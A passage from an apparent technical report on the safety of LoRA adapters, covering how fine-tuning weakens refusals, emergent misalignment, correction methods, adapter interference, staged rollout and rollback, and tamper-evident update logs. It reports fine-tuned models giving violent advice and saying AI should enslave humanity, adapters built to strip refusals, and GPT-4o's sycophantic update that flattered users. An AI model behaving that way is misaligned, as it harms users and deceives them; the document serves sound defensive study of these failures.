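A company is more likely to start from an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. *You Snooze, You Lose* measured an attack success rate of 54.1% for instruction-tuned models with adapters. The rate is usually much lower before fine-tuning. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 2.5% for Gemma-3-4B-it. The two papers used different models and prompts, so the size of the loss of safety is uncertain, but it was probably large.

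The result also depends on the judge. The 69.8% is an average of three measures. A keyword search found no refusal in 86.8% of the answers, while a safety classifier rated only 55.3% as unsafe. Some answers therefore contained neither a refusal nor anything the classifier rated as unsafe.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that harmless training data weakened refusals inconsistently across datasets and training settings, so they mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into 19,000 harmless ones to weaken refusals reliably. The attack success rate rose to 60.6% on Llama and 48.9% on Gemma. Scores on a test of following precise instructions also rose, by about nine and eight points. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have approved both adapters as improvements.

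### Broad effects of narrow training

Training a model on one subject can also change its behavior on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found harmful behavior on topics unrelated to programming. They call this emergent misalignment.

Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a summary in Japanese, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after the training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

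*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original experiments, neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational framing had the same effect, so the training subject alone doesn't explain the result. One plausible explanation is that the model learns something about the intentions behind the examples as well as how to write code.

This finding weakens the case for focusing an audit on an adapter's stated scope and closely related areas. A tester who checked a programming adapter only on programming tasks would find the insecure code but miss the violent advice. Every adapter needs at least a short general safety test, whatever its stated purpose.

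Very small adapters can have this effect too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and uses a similar setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A rank-1 update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 8,192 weights. However, the setup multiplies the update by α/r = 256, while the rank-32 version in the same experiments uses a factor of 2. An auditor measuring an adapter's strength has to include this factor, because the file with the fewest weights may have the largest multiplier.

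Researchers still dispute how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* questions both the effect and its apparent reversal by further training. It examines them by fine-tuning each model on financial advice in three successive rounds. The problem comes from the training examples, so it isn't specific to adapters.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to include safety examples in the adapter's training data. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, this lowered accuracy on questions in the adapters' fields by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The effect ranged from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 1.9, but each model answered only 160 questions, and the standard errors were two to three points. The loss may therefore be modest. A bigger problem is that people who download an adapter rarely have its original training data, so they usually cannot repeat the training with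 safety examples added.

The alternative is to correct the finished update. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues start with a safety-trained model and an earlier checkpoint from before that training. For each weight matrix, they calculate V = W_aligned − W_base and treat the strongest directions in V as a rough guide to where safety training changed the model. They then split the adapter's update into four parts, according to whether its input and output directions fall within those of V. The part that does so on both sides stays unchanged. Every other part b shrinks by a factor:

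γ_b = 1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref)

E_b is the sum of the squared entries in part b, and E_ref is the same sum for the unchanged part plus 5% of the total. If E_b equals E_ref, the correction halves part b. If E_b is four times E_ref, the correction reduces part b to a fifth of its size.

The table compares this correction, CSULoRA, with two older corrections on the adapters trained with unsafe examples. Safe LoRA projects parts of the adapter's update onto directions associated with safety, and RESTA adds a separate safety update to the model. The task score is the average on the instruction-following test.

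| Configuration | Llama, attack success | Llama, task score | Gemma, attack success | Gemma, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Uncorrected adapter | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA removed about 40% of the adapter's gain on Llama and none of it on Gemma. RESTA restored most refusals but left both models worse at the task than they were without an adapter, so an operator would do better to remove the adapter. Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but failed on Llama, so a method's success on one base model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

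CSULoRA did much worse in another group's tests. When *You Snooze, You Lose* applied it to instruction-tuned models with adapters from eight fields, the attack success rate fell only from 54.1% to 43.6%. One likely reason is that different adapters need different corrections. The paper compared the weight changes that safety data produced in adapters from different fields and found an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The two papers used different adapters and prompts, and each proposes its own method, so neither is a neutral test of the other's method.

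The rival method, NeWTral, is a neural network trained on pairs of adapters to convert the version without safety training into the version with it. It cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to about 13%, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The results were weaker on 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, including some that their publishers had designed to be harmful. The share of misuse prompts that received a coherent harmful answer fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two became slightly worse. Across 1,000 prompts, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe, but 61 changed from safe to harmful.

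NeWTral also needs separate training for each base model, and a publisher can design an adapter that cancels almost all of its effect. An operator should therefore test a corrected adapter as thoroughly as a new one.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tries a different approach to misaligned adapters. It merges the adapter into the base model, then trains a fresh adapter on well-behaved examples. The fresh adapter learns its corrections on top of the merged weights, so it may not work on the original base. Unlike these repairs, a guardrail model leaves the adapter's weights unchanged. Answers that pass the guardrail keep their quality, but users lose any legitimate answers it blocks.

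### Interference between ordinary adapters

Even when every adapter is harmless, a combination may perform worse than the base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this with four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. The researchers added all four updates to the base weights at full strength, which gives the same result, apart from rounding, as running the four adapters together without merging them.

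Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. It changed little on a harder mathematics test. The researchers chose these tests to find out whether the model kept its existing abilities, so they don't directly measure refusals.

The GSM8K loss was close to what testing each adapter alone would have predicted. The mathematics adapter alone lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter by 5.3, while the other two had little effect. The same method was less accurate on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, where a mathematics adapter raised the score by 2.9 points and a general language adapter lowered it by 13.3. Adding these effects predicts a loss of 10.4 points, but the measured loss was 5.1. The gap is just under twice its standard error if the four scores are independent, so it is suggestive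 but not conclusive.

Weakening the adapters can often reduce interference. When Aharon and colleagues multiplied every update by 0.5, Llama's GSM8K accuracy returned to 70.5%, and its HumanEval accuracy recovered to 56.1%, still 6.7 points below the base model. But these adapters had few benefits to lose. The mathematics adapter had raised accuracy on the harder mathematics test by only one point, which was within the margin of error. Halving a more useful adapter could remove much of its benefit, and halving a safety adapter could weaken refusals.

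#### Checking where an adapter came from

Aharon and colleagues also found that defective adapters can distort these measurements. Before merging an adapter, they check that its configuration file names the exact base model and that the overall size of its update exceeds a minimum. Two of the adapters they considered for Llama 3.1 failed. A supposed code adapter was nearly empty, with a size of 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the four that passed. The other appeared on Hugging Face as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3.

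A repeat merge of the four adapters that passed scored 61.5% on GSM8K. Adding the nearly empty adapter lowered the score only to 61.2%, while adding the one built for the wrong base model, Llama 3, lowered it to 38.1%. When the researchers replaced the code and medical adapters with the two defective ones, the measured loss grew from 9.2 to 21.7 points, almost entirely because of the Llama 3 adapter.

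A less obvious error occurs when an adapter is nearly empty. Someone who merges it with three others will believe they have tested four working adapters when they have tested only three, so they may underestimate how much interference a fourth would cause.

The researchers attribute the damage from the other defective adapter to the mismatch between base versions. That is plausible, but the adapter's update was also nearly three times as large as the largest update among the adapters that passed, so it might have caused damage even on the correct base version.

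A quick behavioral test on ten short prompts did not expose the mismatch, because the adapter's effect on the model's next-word predictions was within the range of the legitimate adapters. Checking the configuration file was more effective here, but an uploader can enter the wrong base in that file by mistake or on purpose. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets an operator confirm that its base model is the exact version used in a test, but it doesn't prove which base the adapter's developer used.

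To estimate how common these problems are, the researchers checked 80 adapters from Hugging Face search results for two base models. Only six passed. Some files would not load, and many adapters that failed were made for another version of the model and may work well with it. None of the 40 in the Mistral sample named version 0.3, the one the researchers had specified. The 92.5% failure rate is therefore better understood as the risk of downloading a search result without reading its configuration file than as the share of public adapters that are defective.

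Of the 62 adapters that loaded, the researchers counted 11 as nearly empty, but that number depends on their choice of 1.0 as the minimum size, just below the general language adapter's 1.07. An adapter slightly below 1.0 could still have a real effect, and a short comparison of outputs with and without it would show whether it does.

#### Evidence that interference can be small

*LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports better results from a system that selects up to 20 adapters for each input and weights them by relevance, with irrelevant adapters weighted close to zero. Performance was stable on tasks such as translation and question answering, and the paper concludes that destructive interference isn't a dominant effect under this method. This evidence is about task performance, so it doesn't show that refusals survive combining adapters.

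Together with the results from halving the updates, this suggests that interference depends heavily on how the operator combines the adapters. But weighting them separately for each input makes safety testing harder. Two users may receive answers from different mixtures, and because the weights can vary slightly, there can be far more mixtures to test than sets of adapters.

### How many combinations an operator has to test

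As Ding showed, adapters that each pass safety tests can fail them in combination. An operator that wants to allow any combination of 40 adapters therefore has to consider:

- 40 single adapters
- 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs
- 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples

Yoshida and colleagues tested public adapters with 1,523 harmful requests. Using the same requests for 40 adapters would require about 61,000 answers to test each adapter alone, 1.2 million to test every pair and 15 million to test every triple. A large company could complete one round of these tests, but later changes would require more testing. Replacing one adapter affects one single test, 39 pairs and 741 triples, and a new base model affects all of them. The number of possible sets of any size is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

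The problem is much larger for public repositories. A collection of 10,000 adapters contains almost 50 million pairs, and the repository can't control which ones users combine. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) investigates whether developers can predict a failed merge before an adapter finishes training. A reliable prediction could help a repository choose which pairs to test first, but it would not replace a safety test.

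An operator can reasonably test only the combinations of adapters it allows. If it has 40 adapters but sells 12 products, each with a fixed set of adapters, it can put those 12 sets on an approved list and test only those, because no customer will receive any other combination.

This reply holds if the server enforces the list and rejects every other combination. Each entry has to specify the exact versions of the base model and adapters and the strength of each adapter's update, because a set that works at half strength may fail at full strength. The operator has to repeat the tests whenever a version or strength changes. If a combination fails, the tests of individual adapters can help narrow down the cause, but if every adapter passed alone, it may be unclear which developer should fix the problem.

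The reply fails if customers can upload their own adapters or choose freely from a menu, because the operator no longer knows the combinations in advance. It also fails if the system calculates new weights for each request, unless the operator restricts them to a few tested settings. If the weights are published, no one can enforce an approved list, because anyone with the files can load another combination.

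An approved list removes some of the flexibility that makes combining adapters attractive. The operator with 12 products could reuse one adapter in several of them, but it would still need to run final safety tests on 12 systems, the same number as if it had trained 12 full fine-tunes.

Guardrail models are easier to combine than adapters. If an operator runs two guardrails on the same text and blocks it when either one flags it, the pair blocks everything that each would block alone. The pair may block more harmless text than either guardrail alone, but the operator can calculate exactly how much by running each guardrail once on the same examples and counting the harmless ones that at least one flags.

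## Releasing, updating and rolling back an adapter

Tests before a release cover only the prompts the tester chose, so a careful operator introduces a new version gradually and keeps the old one ready. With adapters, this takes less memory because the two versions can share one base model. Adapters do not help the operator notice a problem, which can take much longer than switching back.

### A staged release

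The operator first gives the adapter a version number that it will never reuse. It stores the file with the exact version of the base model, the strength of the update and the test results. Without the test results, someone who has to revert in a hurry can't tell which earlier version was safe.

llm-d's *LoRA Adapter Rollout* gives a concrete example of the remaining steps. llm-d is software for running language models on a cluster of servers, and the example replaces one version of an adapter with another on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights:

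1. Load versions 1 and 2 of the adapter beside each other on the same base model.
2. Let applications request the adapter by a name without a version number, and set a routing rule that sends all these requests to version 1.
3. Change the rule to send 90% of requests to version 1 and 10% to version 2.
4. Compare the two versions. If version 2 does well, move to an even split and then send it all the traffic.
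5. Unload version 1.

Until step 5, the operator can revert by editing the percentages in the routing rule. The applications don't need to change, because their requests don't specify a version. Each response carries the name of the version that produced it, so the operator can compare the two versions' responses afterwards. When llm-d sent 20 test requests at the 90/10 setting, 17 went to version 1 and 3 to version 2. In KServe, another serving system, switching between loaded adapters adds about 1 to 5 milliseconds per request, according to its documentation, *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*.

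Most of the difficulty is in step 4, which llm-d leaves to the operator. Suppose version 2 gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000. If the service receives 5,000 requests a day and sends 10% of them to version 2, there is a 61% chance that version 2 will give no dangerous answers on the first day. The operator would need to send it about 3,000 requests, which would take six days at this rate, to have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Someone would still have to recognize that answer among thousands of ordinary ones.

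In step 5, deleting the old adapter's folder stops the server from loading that adapter again, but a copy can stay in the graphics processor's memory until the server needs the space or the operator unloads it. An operator who might still want to revert should neither delete the folder nor unload the adapter until the new version has run for some time.

The llm-d example loads adapters while the server is running. It runs the model with vLLM, and vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documentation warns against enabling this feature in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. One danger is that anyone who can reach the loading interface could change the behavior of a live product. The operator can avoid this by loading every approved adapter when the server starts, but adding another would then require a restart.

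An operator could use the same routing rule without adapters to split traffic between two full models, two system prompts or, as some services already do, two guardrail versions. The adapter's advantage is that keeping both versions ready takes little extra memory.

### What each extra version costs

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone. The adapter has 17.4 million weights and takes 35 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. The base model has 1.7 billion weights and takes about 3.4 gigabytes at the same precision. The table compares the memory needed to keep several versions loaded.

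| Versions loaded | One base model plus adapters | Separate full models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.47 GB | 6.8 GB |
| 100 | 6.9 GB | 340 GB |

A provider with one product needs only two versions in memory during a release and can keep the older ones on disk. A second full copy of a model this small is easy to hold in memory. For the 32-billion-weight model in llm-d's example, a second copy would take 64 gigabytes of memory, while an adapter typically takes 50 to 500 megabytes, according to KServe.

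An operator with many servers can release a full model gradually without holding two copies on any server, for example by replacing the old model on ten of 100 servers and sending them 10% of the traffic. But every later change in the split, including a return to the old version, means loading tens of gigabytes onto each server that switches. With adapters, every server already holds both versions, so the operator only has to change the routing rule.

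### How long OpenAI took to withdraw a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled back the whole model, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the rollback in enough detail to estimate how long each stage took.

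OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

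The episode therefore lasted about five days. Roughly three passed before OpenAI was sure there was a fault, and restoring the old model took one. An instant swap would have shortened it to about four days. Even that may overstate the benefit, because OpenAI says it took 24 hours in order to keep the service stable and avoid new problems, and a company switching adapters for hundreds of millions of users would probably be careful too. The fastest remedy was changing the system prompt, which needed no new weights.

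OpenAI also had a chance to catch the fault before the release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called this the wrong decision. A longer trial with 10% of users might well have ended the same way, because people often enjoy flattery and rate it highly. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the update's emphasis on short-term feedback.

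Fast switching is more valuable when automatic monitoring can detect a fault within minutes. vLLM describes one such fault, which affects models that divide some of their layers into "experts". Adapters for these models come in two file layouts, and in one server configuration the operator has to declare which layout a file uses. If the declaration is wrong, the adapter loads without an error and the model produces garbage. A check for unreadable answers would catch this almost immediately, so most of the harm would occur while the old version was being restored.

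Separate adapters might also have allowed a more selective rollback. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Restoring the old model removed all of them, including any harmless ones. If each change had been in its own adapter, OpenAI could have tried removing them one at a time. But OpenAI initially thought that changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem together. Some of them also altered how OpenAI scored answers during training, and the effects of a single training run are hard to separate into adapters afterwards.

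### Conditions for a clean rollback

A rollback is clean if the system behaves again as it did before the update, apart from the usual randomness in its answers. Keeping the old adapter file does not guarantee this.

Rollback may not restore the original weights exactly if the operator merged the new adapter into its only copy of the base model at reduced precision. For example, in a number format that keeps three significant digits, adding an update of 0.004 to a base weight of 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Subtracting the update later gives 0.996, which the format can store, so the weight doesn't return to 1.00. The formats that language models use have finer steps, but the same error can occur across a model's billions of weights. Reloading an untouched copy of the base model avoids the problem.

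A rollback can also fail if the developer trained something on top of the version being withdrawn. Suppose adapter 1 raises the model's tendency to refuse a certain request by 3 units, which turns out to be too much. The developer then trains adapter 2 with adapter 1 loaded, and adapter 2 learns to lower the tendency by 1 unit. Removing only adapter 1 leaves the tendency 1 unit lower than it was before either adapter was added. The operator can still safely remove both adapters, but it then loses whatever else adapter 2 had learned.

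Cached activations are easy to overlook when an operator changes adapter versions. To save time, a server stores some of the activations for text it has already processed, such as a long system prompt or the earlier part of a conversation. If version 2 of an adapter produced those activations and version 1 continues from them, the answer comes from a mixture of the two versions that nobody tested. The server therefore has to discard the activations or keep them separate for each version. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for a serving system called Dynamo, describes sending each request to a server that has both the matching adapter and the matching cached activations. A mix-up is more likely if the operator uses vLLM's option to replace an adapter in place, because the old and new weights then have the same name.

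The base model must also be the one the old adapter was trained for. If an operator updated the base and the adapter together, it has to restore both.

Even after a rollback that meets all these conditions, the faulty version's answers remain in users' conversations, and the restored model will read them as context when those conversations continue. OpenAI found that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. An operator withdrawing a version that gave dangerous medical advice would also need to find the people who received that advice, and the version names in its logs would make this easier.

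### Adding safety patches and withdrawing one

Developers often improve a model's safety in rounds. In each round, testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that trick the model into answering harmful requests, and the developers then train the model to refuse them. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes delivering each round as a LoRA "safety patch". The paper tests this by dividing 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and adding one group to the training in each round.

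The patches came from refusal training, in which the model learns from harmful requests paired with safe answers. For comparison, the researchers updated all the weights of the same models with DPO. The table shows the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, after each round.

| Stage | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA patches | Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA patches | Llama-3.1-8B, all weights |
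|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.05% | 40.05% | 18.30% | 18.30% |
| After round 1 | 32.55% | 33.45% | 10.80% | 12.30% |
| After round 2 | 21.70% | 22.90% | 5.75% | 10.70% |
| After round 3 | 14.55% | 21.35% | 1.50% | 8.65% |

The patches barely affected Qwen's general abilities. Its score fell from 70.4 to 69.8 on a broad knowledge test and from 71.2 to 70.2 in mathematics, and its programming score was almost unchanged. Qwen scored about as well after training all the weights, but Llama's knowledge score fell from 54.5 to 44.7, compared with 53.7 with the patches. None of these tests directly measures how often a patched model refuses harmless requests, the side effect users would be most likely to notice.

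This comparison varies both the training method and the number of weights that can change, but a single-round experiment in the same paper separates their effects. With refusal training on safety data alone, changing all of Qwen's weights reduced attack success to 0.05%, while the LoRA patch reduced it to 7.80%. But changing all the weights also cut the mathematics score from 71.2 to 60.4, while the patch lowered it only to 70.2. With DPO, changing all the weights again gave the lower attack success rate, 15.95% compared with 29.40%. So the patches' lead on safety for Qwen in the three-round experiment probably comes from refusal training rather than from LoRA, while LoRA made the loss of other abilities much smaller.

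Suppose that the second patch then turns out to make the model refuse legitimate questions about medicines. The operator would like to remove it and keep the first and third. Mou and colleagues do not establish whether this would work, because they report only the cumulative results and never remove a patch. They also don't state whether they trained each patch on top of the earlier ones, and the answer depends on that:

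- If they trained each patch separately on the original model, the third patch does not rely on the second. Removing the second leaves a combination that is untested but has a reasonable chance of working.
- If they trained the third patch with the first two loaded, it may compensate for the second patch or depend on it.
- If they kept training a single adapter, there is no separate second patch to remove. The operator can only return to the end of round 1 and repeat round 3.

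To explain why the patches do so little damage, the paper compares the eight strongest input directions of each weight matrix's update with the eight strongest of the original weights. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for training all the weights, on a scale where 0 means the directions are unrelated. This is evidence that a patch interferes little with the base model, but it doesn't show whether two patches interfere with each other. Patches that all teach refusal could easily use similar directions.

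A simple, direct test would be to train three patches, remove the second, and compare the result with a model that had received only the first and third. Until someone runs this test, the safe assumption is that an operator can withdraw the latest patch, or restore the model to its state at the end of an earlier round, but has to retest the model after removing a patch from the middle.

### Deleting data along with an adapter

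Operators sometimes have to remove training data as well as faults, for example when a person asks for their records to be erased or a license expires. Deleting the data does not remove what a model learned from it. Chen and colleagues make this point about personal adapters on phones, which keep information learned from a user's choices after the phone has discarded the choices.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is an early solution based on adapters. It divides the training data into groups and trains one adapter on each, so that no document influences more than one adapter. When a user sends a query, a separate retrieval model picks the most relevant adapter. To delete a document, the operator removes it from its group and retrains that group's adapter from scratch.

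The researchers tested the method on four base models with about 7 billion weights each and text from 21 websites. They gave the system the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Higher perplexity means worse prediction, and a perfect prediction scores 1. Perplexity was between 1.4 and 2.9 before deletion, and between 11.9 and 25.8 after the researchers removed the documents and retrained the adapters. Retraining one adapter took as little as one-eightieth of the computation needed to repeat the fine-tuning on all the data.

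The guarantee comes from the procedure rather than the perplexity scores, since the new adapter was never trained on the deleted document. But it covers only the adapter. The base model's original training data may have included the same web page, and another group may contain a copy of the document.

Deletion also requires retraining more adapters as requests accumulate. If the 21 groups were the same size, ten requests for randomly chosen documents would affect about eight groups on average, and 50 requests would affect about 19. Smaller groups would limit the retraining, but the retrieval model would then have more adapters to choose from. With 21 adapters, its first choice was correct between 69% and 81% of the time.

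Later work has applied exact deletion to models without adapters. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded every step of a training run, including the order of the examples and the random seeds. To delete some examples, the system goes back to a checkpoint from before their first use and replays the rest of the training without them. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result was bit-for-bit identical to a separate run that left out the same examples. This works only if the developer kept these records from the beginning, and it can take a lot of computation. If 100 deleted examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the earliest will on average come about 1% of the way in, so the system has to replay about 99% of the training. Dividing the data among adapters requires less retraining when the deletion requests fall in a few groups, but the developer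 has to keep those groups apart during training.

Other methods use an adapter to suppress knowledge instead of deleting the adapter that learned it. *LUNE* (2025) trains a LoRA adapter on negative examples to suppress unwanted knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small "unlearning adapters" after some of the base model's layers without changing the base weights. In both cases the original weights still contain the information, so the suppression lasts only while the adapter is loaded. An operator who rolls back such an adapter because of an unrelated fault will also restore the knowledge that the adapter suppressed.

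Deleting a training record conflicts with the usual advice to keep old versions for a rollback. Every earlier version of an adapter trained on that record still contains information learned from it. The operator therefore has to delete those versions too, along with backups, merged copies and any copy still in a server's memory. If the newest version later proves faulty, the operator may have no earlier version it is allowed to use. It can prepare for this by retraining both the current version and the last reliable one without the record.

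### Tamper-evident update logs

After an incident, an auditor needs to know which updates the operator made and in what order. An ordinary log can record this, but the operator could edit it before the auditor reads it. *AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes such edits detectable with a hash chain. It uses the hash function SHA-256, for which it is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash.

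For update number t, the log stores a description of the update, mₜ, the time, τₜ, and a hash of the change in the weights, H(Δₜ). It combines these with the hash from the previous entry:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(mₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ τₜ))

The symbol ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end. If someone alters entry 7, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who recorded the latest hash on an earlier visit can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches. This check doesn't require the training data or the model's weights.

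In tests with LoRA adapters on models from the Llama family, the log added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, a slowdown of 5.7%, and changed accuracy by less than 0.2%. The method also works when training changes all the weights, but the computer must then hash much more data at each step. For the 1.7-billion-weight model above, an update to all the weights would be about 100 times the size of the adapter. Li and colleagues measured the slowdown only for adapters.

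The log protects the history of updates from later changes, but it doesn't prove that the history was accurate when the company wrote it. Li and colleagues assume that the company carries out its updates correctly. A dishonest company could describe a harmful update as routine maintenance or leave it out. It could also rebuild the whole chain undetected if nobody outside the company had kept an earlier hash, so companies should regularly publish the latest hash or give it to an auditor.

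To be useful after an incident, the log has to cover releases as well as training, including each rollback and each change in the share of traffic an adapter receives. A rollback needs its own entry, because erasing the entry for the faulty release would break the chain. When the operator deletes an adapter to comply with an erasure request, its hash can stay in the log, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The log can show when the operator recorded the deletion, but not whether a copy of the file survives elsewhere.

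## Moving adapters to a new base model

An operator can replace one adapter without changing the others, but replacing the base model affects every adapter because each was trained to correct the outputs of a particular set of weights. A fully fine-tuned model avoids this problem because it contains its own full set of weights. It will keep working after its base becomes obsolete, but it gains nothing from the new base model.

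### Why an old adapter may fit badly

If U is the change that the provider makes to a weight matrix of the base model, and ΔW is the old adapter's update, the new weights are:

W_new = W₀ + U + ΔW

An adapter is trained to work with the old base model, before the update to that model exists. Suppose a task needs a layer to output 10. The old base outputs 7, so the adapter learns to add 3. If the new base outputs 9, it is closer to the target, but the old adapter raises the result to 12, which is less accurate than the old combination.

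Updating the base model may also change the adapter's input. A LoRA adapter responds to certain patterns in the activations from earlier layers. If those patterns change, the adapter may apply its correction to the wrong inputs or not apply it at all.

An adapter trained for Qwen3-1.7B can't load on its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers instead of 28 and uses a different type of attention in three-quarters of them. An update that keeps the same architecture is riskier, because the old adapter loads without an error but may work less well. Chen and colleagues tested this with adapters trained on how individual users tag films. When they copied the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same layers, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

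Xu and colleagues found a similar partial loss with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained an adapter for it, then trained the base further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order. After each stage, they tested the old adapter on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original base, but better than the updated base did alone. Doing better than the base alone is easy, because in the paper's main experiments Llama scored only 24% to 26% on MMLU without an adapter, about the same as guessing among four choices. So some of the adapter's gain may come from teaching the model the expected answer format.

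The loss did not consistently grow with more training. The old adapter worked best on the last of the four updated bases, possibly because news articles resemble Llama's original training data. An operator therefore can't judge compatibility from the size of the update alone.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues updated the base with a different dataset and varied the strengths of the base update and the old adapter. With both at full strength, accuracy was 35.6% on 20News, which involves sorting documents into 20 topics, and 52.4% on MMLU. Tuning the strengths raised accuracy to 77.2% on 20News and 73.4% on MMLU.

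These gaps may exaggerate the harm from simply reusing an adapter. In the paper's formula for the repair, the combined changes go on top of a base that already includes the update:

W = W₀ + U + αUᵣ + βΔW

Uᵣ is a low-rank version of U. If the second test used this formula, setting α to 1 counted the base update roughly twice. Simply loading the old adapter would mean α = 0 and β = 1. The finding that the old adapter usually needed strengthening is more reliable. Across six tasks and three base updates, the best β was always between 1.4 and 1.9.

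### Repairing an adapter instead of starting again

Xu and colleagues' method, ReLoRA, repairs an adapter in two steps. It first searches for the values of α and β that give the best starting point. Testing every combination of ten values of each would take 100 tests, so ReLoRA uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next pair. It stops after 20 tests, each measuring the error on 512 examples of the task.

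The second step trains the adapter on the task again, with a penalty for moving away from the starting matrices A₀ and B₀:

L = L_task + (λ/2)(‖A − A₀‖² + ‖B − B₀‖²)

The penalty strength λ starts at 0.001 and later drops to 0.0001, so the adapter stays close to a good starting point at first and can adjust more freely later.

The paper's headline result is that ReLoRA was up to 8.9 times faster than training a new adapter. This figure comes from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. ReLoRA took 8 hours to reach 91% accuracy, and a new adapter took 71. But the paper also lists 47 hours as the total time to train a new MNLI adapter, so the 71-hour and 47-hour figures can't describe the same run.

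The total for all six tasks is a better guide. Training new adapters took 12,628 minutes, while ReLoRA took 5,437 including the search, so ReLoRA was 2.3 times faster. Loading the old adapters and fine-tuning them in the ordinary way took 6,671 minutes, so reuse alone accounted for about 83% of the time saved. Average accuracy was 88.8% for new adapters, 89.2% for ordinary fine-tuning of the old ones and 89.9% for ReLoRA.

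The base updates in these main experiments were rank-64 LoRA updates, because the researchers didn't have the hardware to train all the weights. A provider's new base model may differ much more from the old one, and the old adapters may then be less useful as a starting point.

### The cost of updating 2,000 adapters

Xu and colleagues estimate that an operator with 2,000 adapters, each taking 4 hours to train on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor (GPU), would need 8,000 GPU-hours to retrain them for every base update. That would take 80 hours on 100 GPUs. If ReLoRA's average saving applied here, the total would fall to about 3,450 GPU-hours.

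The estimate leaves out testing, but ReLoRA's search gives a rough idea of how much time that might add. The search took 4,573 seconds to score 20 × 512 = 10,240 MMLU examples, or about 0.45 seconds each. At that rate, running the 1,523 harmful requests from Yoshida and colleagues' study on all 2,000 adapters would take about 380 GPU-hours, if the search used one GPU.

The real figure would probably be much higher, because the search only scores known answers. In a safety test, the model has to write an answer and a judge has to grade it. If that took ten times as long, testing would add 3,800 GPU-hours, almost half as many as retraining takes. The operator would also have to retest its approved combinations, rebuild any audit tools trained for the old base, and release the replacement adapters in stages.

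### Alternatives to retraining

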